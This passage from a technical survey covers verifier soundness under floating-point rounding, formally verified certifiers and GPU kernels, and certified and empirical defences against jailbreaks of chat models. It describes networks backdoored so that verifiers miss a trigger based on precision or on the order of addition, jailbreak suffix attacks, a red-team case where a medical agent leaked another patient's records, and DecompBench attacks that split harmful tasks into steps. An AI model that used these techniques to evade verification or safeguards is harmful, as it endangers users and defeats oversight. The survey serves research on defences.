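*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this problem by adding a test at the place of deployment. The method builds an abstraction of perception from sample runs, derives a guarantee, and then uses data from the deployment site to check whether the guarantee is still valid there. In *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (November 2026), a Stanford group still described autonomous taxiing as an unsolved challenge.

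## Whether a proof about the network holds for the program that runs it

A proof about a network can fail because its model of the computer is wrong, just as a safety proof for a car can fail because its model of the brakes is wrong. Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, in which every sum is exact. The computer that runs the network rounds the result of almost every operation, and it may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

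### The network, the verifier and the deployed program

Computers usually store a network's values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits. Single precision (float32) keeps 24 and double precision (float64) keeps 53. The exact value of

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

is 1, and a computer working in double precision gets 1. In single precision, the numbers just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, are two apart. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 therefore rounds back to 2²⁴, and the result is 0. If the computer does the subtraction first, as in 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, it gets 1 in single precision too.

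Suppose one node of a network computes this sum. The network over real numbers outputs 1, and a verifier working in double precision also gets 1, but a deployed program that adds from left to right in single precision outputs 0. A proof that the output is always 1 then holds for the network over real numbers but not for the deployed program.

The deployed program often has no fixed order of operations. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and adds them in an order that depends on its software and hardware. *TAO* (2025) attributes the variation in results to such sums, to software that merges several operations into one, and to scheduling. Some systems force identical results on every run, but they are slower and take a lot of engineering.

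A well-known remedy for rounding errors inside the verifier is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If the verifier does this in single precision and adds from left to right, it gets an interval from 0 to 2 for the sum above, which contains both the exact value, 1, and the deployed program's 0. If it does the subtraction first, it gets an interval containing only 1. This is correct for the real-number network but excludes the 0 that the program outputs when it adds from left to right.

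Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that this problem is general. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the real-number network, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed program can produce. Careful rounding ensures theoretical soundness, but practical soundness also requires the verifier to perform operations in the same order as the deployed program or, where that order varies, in an order that produces the most extreme result. Simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not always produce that order, and the researchers suspect that finding it is NP-hard. Their proof covers intervals, as well as CROWN and its relatives, which reduce to intervals for a plain sum. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because the verifier's proof would still be about the real-number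 network.

### Honest rounding and dishonest networks

The practical danger depends on who built the network and who chooses its inputs. Jia and Rinard (2020) considered two attackers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. One can choose inputs to an honestly trained network, and the other can also supply the network.

Rounding errors are tiny in a network that an attacker did not design, so they can change the answer only where the margin is almost zero. Jia and Rinard proved that if a continuous network is robust somewhere and does not give every input the same label, it has inputs whose smallest margin is positive but as close to zero as one likes. They looked for such inputs by changing the brightness of ordinary pictures. For networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, they found pictures that the complete verifier MIPVerify had declared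 robust, although the deployed program gave a different label to a neighbour of each picture inside the perturbation set. They did this for several ways of computing the same network in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, with a separate search for each because the rounding errors differ. When the attacker could also design the network, Jia and Rinard made CROWN return wrong bounds.

Szász and colleagues assumed the more powerful attacker, who builds a network to deceive the verifier. They hid a second behaviour in a digit classifier that Wong and Kolter had trained to be robust. The trigger was a property of the computer, such as its precision or order of addition, rather than anything in the picture. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, one of the altered networks classified 98.11% of test digits correctly when given ten at a time, and 0.11% when given one at a time.

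Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, including β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, on 100 test digits. All eight detected the hidden behaviour in the network just described. None detected it in a network that misbehaved only at a precision different from the verifier's, or in the network with the hardest trigger based on the order of addition. The order-of-addition result is partly theoretical, because that network behaved normally in all eight computing environments they tried, although other permitted orders would trigger the hidden behaviour. The precision trigger worked as designed, reducing accuracy to 0.11%.

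There is better evidence about how often rounding produces false certificates in practice for networks not designed to fool a verifier. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested certificates for three image classifiers with a known limit on their rate of change. In single precision, he found false certificates only at ℓ2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, his search found none for any test image. In half precision (float16), which keeps only 11 binary digits, he found false certificates at larger radii, up to about 0.009.

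The result changed when Murray deliberately altered the digit classifier's weights to make its rounding errors about a million times larger. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but Murray found counterexamples to 24 of those certificates. For similarly altered networks trained on clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, he refuted 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates. The true figures may be higher, because his search can miss counterexamples.

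Rounding therefore poses little risk to a company that verifies its own honestly trained network in single precision at ordinary radii. The risk is much greater when a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a stranger's network, because the stranger can design the network to exploit the verifier's assumptions.

### How researchers catch wrong verifiers

Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs, and a false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample. If no tool finds a counterexample to a specification, nobody knows whether the proofs are right or every search missed one.

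*SoundnessBench* (2024) avoids this uncertainty by testing verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples. It trains each network to misclassify certain chosen inputs and to be correct and robust on most others, so that the attacks verifiers run at the start will not find the planted inputs. A verifier that reports a proof despite a planted counterexample must be wrong. The benchmark's 206 planted counterexamples exposed bugs in three leading verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

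The α,β-CROWN team later submitted a version of the benchmark to VNN-COMP. In the 2025 edition, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, every instance in the benchmark had a counterexample. Passing the benchmark does not show that a verifier is sound, because the verifier could still have a bug in an operation that the benchmark's simple networks do not use.

Rounding also matters when judging counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples whose inputs were outside the allowed range by up to a small tolerance. Suppose a network is safe for every input up to 0.5 and unsafe just above it. One tool could correctly prove that the network is safe up to 0.5 while another submitted an input slightly above 0.5 as a counterexample, and the organisers could have counted both answers as correct.

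For 2026, Ladner and colleagues removed the tolerance on inputs. The organisers run each submitted input through a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime. If the output violates the specification exactly, they accept the counterexample and penalise any tool that reported a proof. If the output is only within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that found it gets full points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that reported a proof. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so whether they accept a counterexample very near the limit could depend on the details of the computation. The organisers acknowledge this and call the rule a compromise. It makes their verdicts reproducible, but they are checking with floating-point arithmetic, while most of the tools prove statements about real numbers.

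### A certifier with a proof of its own

One fix is to prove the certifier correct. Tobler and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, using Dafny, a language whose tools check a program against a formal statement of what it should do. Their certifier is for ReLU networks trained in the style of GloRo, the Carnegie Mellon method that limits how fast the scores can change. It computes the limits once per network, then only has to check the margin for each input. This takes so little code that a complete proof is feasible, whereas proving a large branch-and-bound verifier correct would be a far bigger task.

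The certifier works with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. The fractions become very long, and according to Murray the preparation takes tens of hours for the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network. Users still have to trust Dafny and the compiler for the verified code, and assume that the network itself runs without rounding. Murray's false certificates were all for this certifier's method, which shows that a proof about the verifier does not guarantee that its certificates hold for the deployed program.

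### Making room for rounding errors

Murray's own certifier closes that gap for a limited class of networks. A deployed network has no useful Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its output jump however close two inputs are. He therefore kept the constant of the real-number network and bounded the rounding errors separately. Let m̂(x) be the margin that the deployed program computes, and L the limit on how fast the real margin changes. The certificate holds if, for every rival class,

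m̂(x) > L·ε + E₁ + E₂.

E₁ is the most that rounding could have enlarged the computed margin at x. The real margin can fall by at most L·ε between x and another input in the perturbation set. E₂ is the most that rounding could reduce the computed margin at that other input.

Murray computes both errors layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm, and it adds new error in proportion to the size of its values. The certifier also checks at every layer that no number can become too large to store. The error bound holds for any order of addition, even an unpredictable one.

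The table shows the percentage certified accuracy in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision before deployment and used the measured difference to tighten the error bounds.

| Data | ℓ2 radius | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
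| Characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 |
| Particle physics | 0.1 | 62.7 | 59.1 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 |

Allowing for rounding lowers certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where it falls by more than half without the measurements. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input values, while the term L·ε grows with the radius. CIFAR-10 combines large inputs with a small radius, so the errors take up much more of the margin. Network size does not explain the drop, because the network for 62 classes of characters has the same design and loses less than one point. Allowing for rounding does not lower certified accuracy in double precision, but in half precision the method certifies no images.

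Certification takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop. Murray also replaced most of the exact fractions with double-precision numbers and a bound on their errors, which cut the preparation time for CIFAR-10 from tens of hours to 20 seconds. To his knowledge, ERAN is the only other public tool that accounts for floating-point rounding in networks of this size. In his comparison, ERAN's single-precision mode certified almost nothing on four of the five networks.

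Another approach translates the network into ordinary program code and checks it with a general software verifier that handles floating-point numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) is the first rigorous study of this approach. Its largest network has about 170,000 parameters, and Murray reports that the verifiers solved few of the problems.

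Murray proved his theorems in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. He developed the proofs with AI models, then audited the definitions, axioms and theorem statements himself. Three things remain outside the proofs:

- The certifier he actually ran is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Its exact-arithmetic part gives the same results as the verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues on their three networks.
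- The deployed program must round each operation to the nearest number. TensorFlow, another common machine-learning library, turns the very smallest numbers into zero in single precision, so Murray ran the networks with simpler code.
- The theory does not yet cover merged operations, special hardware routines or low-precision accelerators, which are common in large deployments.

### One definition for running and proving

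Like rounding, exporting a network can make the verified version differ from the deployed one. Developers usually write a network in one system, export it to an exchange format and give the exported copy to a verifier. The copy may treat the edges of an image differently or ignore the wrong tokens in a text. The certificate then holds for the exported copy but does not necessarily hold for the deployed network.

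George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, replaced this chain with a single definition in Lean. Their coauthors include Huan Zhang and Xiangru Zhong of the α,β-CROWN team. A user writes the network in a style close to PyTorch, and TorchLean translates it into a graph of basic operations with exact mathematical meanings. The same graph can run on single-precision numbers, support proofs over real numbers, or compute bounds using intervals. The size of each table of numbers is part of its type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers do not fit together.

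TorchLean also accepts certificates from other verifiers and checks them against the graph. As in proof-producing verifiers, a fast, complicated program searches for a proof and a small, trusted program checks it. This suits bound propagation, because the checker only has to confirm the bound that the verifier's slopes produce, regardless of how the verifier chose them. A bug in the search can prevent a proof, but the checker would reject a false one. The extra work depends on the length of the proof. For branch and bound, the checker would have to confirm every remaining case, and there can be many thousands.

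The user still has to trust Lean, the definition of the network and the specification. If the network runs on a graphics processor, the user must also trust the programs that carry out its operations. George and colleagues say their proofs do not cover these programs.

### Integer arithmetic

Networks that calculate with integers avoid much of the difficulty. In integer arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in any order, as long as the computer can store every intermediate result. Jia and Rinard recommend these quantized networks as one way to eliminate floating-point problems. Fixed-point arithmetic keeps a set number of digits after the point. Szász and colleagues mention it as a possible way to achieve practical soundness because its rounding errors have a known limit.

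Quantization turns the network into a different function, so a proof about the original does not carry over automatically. The new function's output changes in steps, which can make it hard to bound, as with the traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition. Even when a proof succeeds, users have to trust that the verifier models the rescaling between layers exactly as the chip performs it.

### Proofs about graphics processor programs

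TorchLean assumes, without proof, that its kernels are correct. Kernels are small programs that a graphics processor runs, for example to multiply two matrices. Language models now write many of them, and the usual check is to compare the output with a reference on a few random inputs. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shrestha (2026) re-examined 2,638 machine-written kernels that had passed such a check and found that 39.5% had errors that rounding could not explain. Some returned a finite number where the right answer was infinite, and others failed when the size of the input changed. His tool is a stricter set of tests, so it does not prove that the remaining kernels are correct.

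TensorLean, which researchers at Columbia University and the security company CertiK introduced in November 2026, does provide proofs. Sutter (2026), in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*, describes how it works. A developer writes in Lean what the kernel should compute. The tool then examines the kernel in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's processors, and tries to prove four properties:

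1. No two parts of the program interfere by using the same memory at the same time.
2. The program finishes.
3. The output is correct within a stated tolerance.
4. The program leaves all other memory unchanged.

For the third property, TensorLean proves that the kernel's formula is algebraically identical to the specification, then bounds the rounding error separately. Its proofs about interference cover every thread and every pass through a loop at once.

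The researchers checked 149 kernel instances, including every kernel in three versions of FlashAttention, which is widely used to compute attention in language models. They proved 83 correct, and the other 66 led them to 38 bugs in six projects, including 23 in FlashAttention. One of the bugs was a timing error that had never appeared in 17,760 test runs. The resources required are moderate for formal verification, with about 10,000 lines of specification for 151,000 lines of kernel code, and the proofs run on a 16-core workstation.

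A TensorLean proof depends on the specification, the program that reads PTX, the formal description of what PTX instructions do, Lean's proof checker, and two automatic solvers, Z3 and cvc5. For the proof to hold for the running program, Nvidia's software must also translate PTX into machine instructions correctly, and the chip must execute them correctly. A proof about a kernel does not establish that the network is robust. That would require adding up the tolerances of all the network's kernels and showing that the margin is large enough to absorb them, much as Murray does with E₁ and E₂.

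Two other projects from November 2026 require users to trust different things. *LARK* (2026) assumes exact arithmetic and treats the processor's approximate instructions as exact, so its proofs do not cover rounding. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) uses language models to write the proofs. Users need to trust the specification, its preconditions, the formal model of PTX and Lean's checker, but not the language models.

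### The proof checker

TorchLean and all three kernel projects rely on Lean's proof checker, which has had bugs too. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding weaknesses in the checker. In August 2026, Lean's developers published two reports on soundness bugs, which can let a false proof through. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and users can run a proof through all of them.

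One of the four, con-leche, has its own proof of consistency. Claude wrote the program and the proof under close human supervision. The proof assumes that the set theory in which it models Lean is consistent. The official checker, which had the earlier bugs, checked the proof. Con-leche checks Lean's entire mathematical library in about 100 seconds, so the extra assurance takes little time.

The proof does not cover the compiler and supporting software that turn con-leche into a running program. The developers therefore wrote a second version in another language, Rust, and proved that it follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that both languages' compilers have the same bug, so a proof that passes both checkers is well protected against such bugs.

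## Language models and manipulation by prompts

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a prompt known as a jailbreak can often get around this training. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and their colleagues showed that automated search could find jailbreaks for chat models. By the end of that year, two other groups had proposed certificates against such attacks.

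These certificates are much narrower than those for image classifiers. Some of the obstacles are matters of scale and technique, since chat models are far larger and attention is hard to bound. It is also hard in principle to state what should be certified, because text has no natural measure of a small change and harmful output has no exact definition.

### What stands in the way

Even a small chat model has about 7 billion parameters, some 50 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. Attention also makes verification harder, and the competition's winning verifier struggled even with very small transformers. A chat model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so some bound on its outputs must exist, but computing one tight enough to use is difficult. Better algorithms and hardware could help. Randomized smoothing and the certificates below avoid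 the problems of size and attention by treating the model as a black box.

Distance is a deeper problem. A photograph of a truck still shows a truck after every pixel changes by two brightness steps. For text, one can count changed characters, but the count has little to do with meaning. Suppose a chat model should refuse to explain lock-picking, and consider four questions:

- "How do I pick a lock?"
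- "How do I pick a sock?"
- "How do I bake a cake?"
- "What opens a door when the key is lost?"

The sock question is harmless, but it differs from the lock question by only one character. The door question asks for much the same information as the lock question, but it is at least 18 edits away because it is 18 characters longer. A certificate for up to five changed characters covers a huge number of misspellings of the lock question but not the door question. Raising the limit to 18 does not help, because it would also cover the cake question, which is eight edits away and which the model should answer.

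The attacker's situation also differs because a user who wants harmful output has no reason to make changes to the prompt hard to notice, as Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. The added text can even be longer than the request.

The other problem of principle is defining a wrong output. An image classifier is wrong if it gives the wrong label, but *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) calls deciding whether a response is objectionable "oftentimes subjective". The paper assumes a judge, a function that returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. In practice the judge is another program, and it makes mistakes. When heavy noise made a prompt unreadable, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and several common judges counted this reply as a jailbreak. A better judge would make fewer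 such errors, but any proof would still be about the judge's verdicts. The same difficulty is central to the dispute over whether anyone can prove general AI systems harmless.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues, at Harvard and the University of Maryland, put a safety filter in front of the chat model. The filter is a second model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Their method, erase-and-check, covers any harmful prompt to which an attacker has added up to d tokens. In the simplest version, the attacker adds them all at the end:

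1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

If the attacker added 12 tokens, the version with 12 tokens erased is the original request. The method therefore rejects the altered prompt whenever the filter would have rejected the original, no matter how the attacker found the extra text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible additions of exactly 20 tokens. The method covers all of them, and all shorter ones, with 21 runs of the filter.

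The only assumption is that the filter recognises the plain request. Certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore at least the filter's ordinary accuracy on them. A filter built from the language model Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, detected all 120 harmful prompts in its test. These came from the same collection as its training examples, so the perfect score is weak evidence that it would detect requests written in a different style. The erasing is essential because, without it, an attack that added only 12 tokens reduced the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero.

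Checking more versions of a prompt makes it more likely that a harmless one is rejected. With checks for additions at the end, the two filters still passed about 97% and 98% of safe prompts. Running time depends mostly on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 20-token prompt, erasing up to six tokens from the end takes seven checks, but erasing up to six from anywhere takes 60,460. In the tests, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds per prompt to check for one added block of up to 30 tokens anywhere in the text, and 28 seconds to check for six scattered tokens.

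The guarantee does not cover a rephrased request, because erasing tokens from it does not recover the original wording. Whether the filter catches such a request has to be tested.

### SmoothLLM and fragile attacks

Robey and colleagues, then at the University of Pennsylvania, adapted randomized smoothing to prompts. Their method, SmoothLLM, makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share q of the characters in each, and sends the copies to the chat model. A judge labels each response, and the system returns a response whose label matches the majority.

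The idea came from a pattern in the attacks of the time, which added a string of characters, or suffix, to a harmful request. Changing 10% of the characters in the suffix often reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%. Robey and colleagues turned this into an assumption. A suffix is k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and succeeds otherwise. If α is the probability that one altered copy does not jailbreak the model, the defence succeeds with probability

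Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every whole number t from N/2 to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The assumption makes it possible to calculate α, which is essentially the chance that at least k of the random changes land in the suffix. If α is 0.8, ten copies raise the probability of success to 99.4%. If α is 0.4, they lower it to 37%, so voting helps only if most altered copies are safe.

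SmoothLLM's guarantee is much weaker than the smoothing theorem for images, which covers every attack within the radius. The SmoothLLM formula covers only harmful requests with a k-unstable suffix, and an attacker need not use one.

SmoothLLM worked well against the suffix attacks in the tests. With more than six copies of each prompt, it cut the success rate of one leading attack from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, an open chat model, and from about 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. An attack designed with SmoothLLM in mind did no better. On Vicuna and GPT-4, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of an attack whose prompts are in ordinary language.

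Each prompt requires N runs of the model, and the noise makes ordinary answers worse. Llama 2's accuracy on a common-sense reasoning test fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed in each copy. A variant largely avoids this loss by answering the unaltered prompt when the vote indicates no jailbreak. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random characters with rewrites that keep the meaning, and reports a better balance between robustness and ordinary performance. Rewriting suits language better than misspelling, but a certificate would require knowing how often two different prompts lead to the same rewrite.

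### A probabilistic version of the assumption

In November 2025, two researchers at the California Institute of Technology tested the k-unstable assumption and found that it fails. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often attacks on Llama 2 still worked after k characters of the suffix had changed. For random replacements, the success rate followed the curve

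0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which falls quickly but levels off at 1.3% instead of reaching zero.

They therefore assumed only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters have changed. Then α is at least (1 − ε) times the probability that k or more changes land in the suffix. In their example, an organisation accepts an ε of 0.05, and the curve gives k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 of the 240. At least six changes land in the suffix about 98% of the time, so α is at least 0.93. They recommend ten copies for a 95% guarantee, though by the formula two would be enough.

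The weak point is ε, because the formula requires it to hold for each attack, while the curve is an average over many attacks. If 5% of attacks still worked after every change and the rest always failed, the average would be 5%, but no number of copies would stop the attacks that worked. The curve also describes known attacks on two models with 7 billion parameters each, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that it may not apply to others. Their certificate is best read as a forecast of how SmoothLLM will perform against attacks like those already measured.

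### Hiding part of the prompt

A certificate for changed tokens can hold without any assumptions about the attack. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies Levine and Feizi's method for pixels to tokens. The system shows the model a random selection of the tokens in a user's message, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote between refusing and complying. Chat models cope badly with missing words, so Cheng and colleagues also trained theirs to recognise harmful requests from partial text.

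The certificate covers every version of a message with up to r tokens replaced. Let ρ be the probability that a random selection misses all r of them. The attacker can then change at most a share 1 − ρ of the votes. Each changed vote takes one from the winning side and gives one to the other, so the result is safe if the winner's lead is greater than

2(1 − ρ).

The paper's proof derives this condition, but the theorem and the algorithm use 1 − 2ρ, which is too low by 1. The mistake invalidates the main results. If the model sees 70% of the tokens, a selection misses any given token 30% of the time, so ρ is 0.3 for a single change. The correct required lead, 2 − 2ρ, is then 140% of the votes, which is impossible.

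The table compares the reported certificates with the maximum that the correct condition allows. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing yields about 25% accuracy.

| Tokens shown | Reported median (tokens changed) | Most the correct condition allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
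| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

The mistaken formula does not produce the reported figures either. With the 100,000 samples that Cheng and colleagues used, it could certify at most seven changed tokens at 70%, but they report a median of eight in one table and an average of 14.6 in another. A valid certificate of this kind therefore requires hiding more than half of the message, which makes the model much less useful.

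The measured results do not depend on the theorem. At 70%, the success rate of one strong attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, so the method is a promising defence even without a proof. The certification experiments took about 450 hours of H100 GPU time.

### Conversations

Guarantees for single prompts weaken quickly in a conversation. If a model stays safe with a probability of at least 95% in each turn, the guarantee falls to about 60% over 10 turns (0.95¹⁰) and about 36% over 20. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (August 2026), Liu, Chong and colleagues looked for assumptions under which the guarantee declines more slowly.

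They sorted the states of a conversation into clusters and separately bounded the probability of staying safe within a cluster and the probability of staying safe when moving to another. If most turns stay within a safe cluster, the product of these bounds falls more slowly. In one example with 20 turns, the guarantee rises from 12% to 24%. They also assumed "safety persistence", meaning that each turn has at least a fixed probability of preserving most of the conversation's distance from unsafe states.

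The table shows results in per cent. The bounds cover attackers who can change up to five characters in each message. The observed figures come from 100 trials of an attack that escalates over several turns.

| Model | Bound, 5 turns | Observed safe, 5 turns | Bound, 10 turns | Observed safe, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55 | 78 | 32 | 62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 74 | 28 | 58 |
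| Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 65 | 22 | 49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40 | 62 | 18 | 45 |
| Llama 2 7B | 36 | 55 | 13 | 38 |
| Vicuna 7B | 28 | 46 | 8 | 30 |

The observed figures are all higher than the bounds, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover escalating attacks, which change the meaning of a message and so fall outside the five-character limit. The bounds also require the worst case over every permitted message and state, but they estimated the probabilities from 100 samples per cluster, which can miss the worst case. Using a different judge changed Llama 2's five-turn bound from 36% to 33%. Certifying one of the open models took about two and a half hours on a single graphics processor. All six models are now old.

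### Circuit breakers

Most defences for chat models come without a proof. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), found far fewer studies of defences than of attacks. Many of the defences also take a lot of compute to train or run.

One of the best-known defenses came from Carnegie Mellon, the Center for AI Safety and the company Gray Swan. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that acts on the model's internal representations instead of its prompts. Because many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, the method was designed to make the model unable to continue such an answer once it had begun. Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, whose certified networks appear in earlier sections, were among the coauthors.

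The method fine-tunes a model on two sets of examples. One contains harmful responses, and the other contains ordinary conversations and appropriate refusals. Let r be the list of internal values that the original model computes at a chosen layer, and r′ the list from the model in training. The loss is

c₁·max(0, cos(r, r′)) + c₂·‖r − r′‖,

with the first term computed on harmful examples and the second on the others. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training therefore turns the internal values for harmful text away from their original direction, while keeping those for ordinary text in place. When the trained model starts a harmful answer, its internal values change abruptly and the answer breaks down.

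Zou and colleagues tested plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack that they had not used in training. On average, Llama-3-8B complied with 38.1% of harmful requests before the change and 3.8% after it. For Mistral-7B, the rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for a version trained against one specific attack. Scores on tests of ability fell by less than 1%, but those tests do not measure refusals of harmless requests, which rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3.

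The defence covered single-turn conversations and content that a model should never produce. It worked less well on kinds of harm unlike those in its training examples. The robustness figures were also too optimistic for the strongest attackers. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reported that an improved attack succeeded 100% of the time when the attacker had direct access to the model's internal inputs, where Zou and colleagues had measured less than 10% for Llama-3. Ordinary users of a chat service do not have such access, so the result does not show that the defence fails against them, but it repeats the pattern that Athalye and colleagues found in defences for image classifiers.

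### Public red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Researchers who test their own defence may overlook attacks that would break it, so an open competition with prizes is a harder test. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large public challenge on the Gray Swan Arena, an online platform where participants attack AI models for money. Competitions there have covered malicious code, misinformation, violent or illegal content, and attacks through images.

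The challenge targeted agents, models that can use tools such as databases and email. In one successful attack, a user persuaded a medical assistant over several turns to look up and reveal another patient's records. Agents can cause harm through their actions, and harmful actions are sometimes easier to define than harmful text. The rule "never open the records of a patient other than the user" is close to an exact specification, unlike "never write anything harmful".

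The organisers add successful attacks to their benchmarks and rankings, so the test becomes harder over time. But if nobody breaks a model, the evidence of robustness is only as strong as the participants' skill and effort.

### Harmless steps, harmful result

An attacker can avoid sending any harmful prompt by dividing a harmful task into steps that each look innocent and giving them to an agent separately. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents DecompBench, a benchmark developed at Carnegie Mellon to measure how well agents resist such attacks. The university announced DecompBench in November 2026 alongside a browser extension that warns users about risky chatbot replies (Williams, 2026, *A Browser Extension for Users, a Stress Test for Developers*).

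DecompBench has 253 harmful tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. The agents work in a simulated company with databases, messaging and file storage. Each agent receives each task once as a single request and once as a series of steps, six on average. The benchmark erases the agent's memory between steps to imitate an attacker who uses several accounts. Three safety filters, each seeing one step at a time, labelled about 97% of the steps harmless.

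The seven agents included two leading models from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The table gives results as percentages. A task counts as refused if the agent refused any step of it.

| | Refused, single request | Refused, in steps | Completed, single request | Completed, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents, including both leading models | 88.3–96.4 | 5.5–16.6 | at most 2.8 | 42.7–68.3 |
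| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

Both leading models are good at refusing an openly harmful task, but they seldom refuse the same task when it is split into pieces. When agents failed to complete a divided task, the cause was usually a mistake in carrying it out, and only 2.8% to 32.1% of these failures involved a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. Models that make fewer mistakes in carrying out tasks could complete more of these attacks unless their safeguards also improve.

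The exact rates depend on the test. The researchers ran the largest models only once, and a language model was used to judge about a quarter of the checks for success. Its judgments matched a human's on 91% of a sample. These uncertainties are small compared with the difference between the two ways of presenting a task.

A certificate for single prompts cannot prevent an attack that splits a harmful task across several requests, even if it covers every rephrasing, because answering each request is the correct behaviour. The specification would have to cover the combined effect of many requests. One proposed defence keeps a record of each user's recent requests and checks whether they add up to something harmful, but an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts or over models from different companies.

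## The research groups at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere

DecompBench measures how often attacks succeed and provides no certificates. Since 2023, several of the Carnegie Mellon researchers who helped create certified robustness have moved towards this kind of work. Others at the university still work on proofs, mainly for physical systems. The leading verifiers now come from other universities, and no Carnegie Mellon team entered the 2026 verification competition.

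### From certificates to language models

Zico Kolter heads Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department. He coauthored many of the certificate papers discussed in earlier sections, which date from 2017 to 2022. In 2023 his team showed that automated search could get past the safeguards of chat models, and in 2024 he helped develop circuit breakers. He told The New York Times of the 2023 attacks, "There is no obvious solution," according to the university's profile *Zico Kolter*. On his website, Kolter describes much of his group's work as making deep learning more robust and safer, without mentioning proof.

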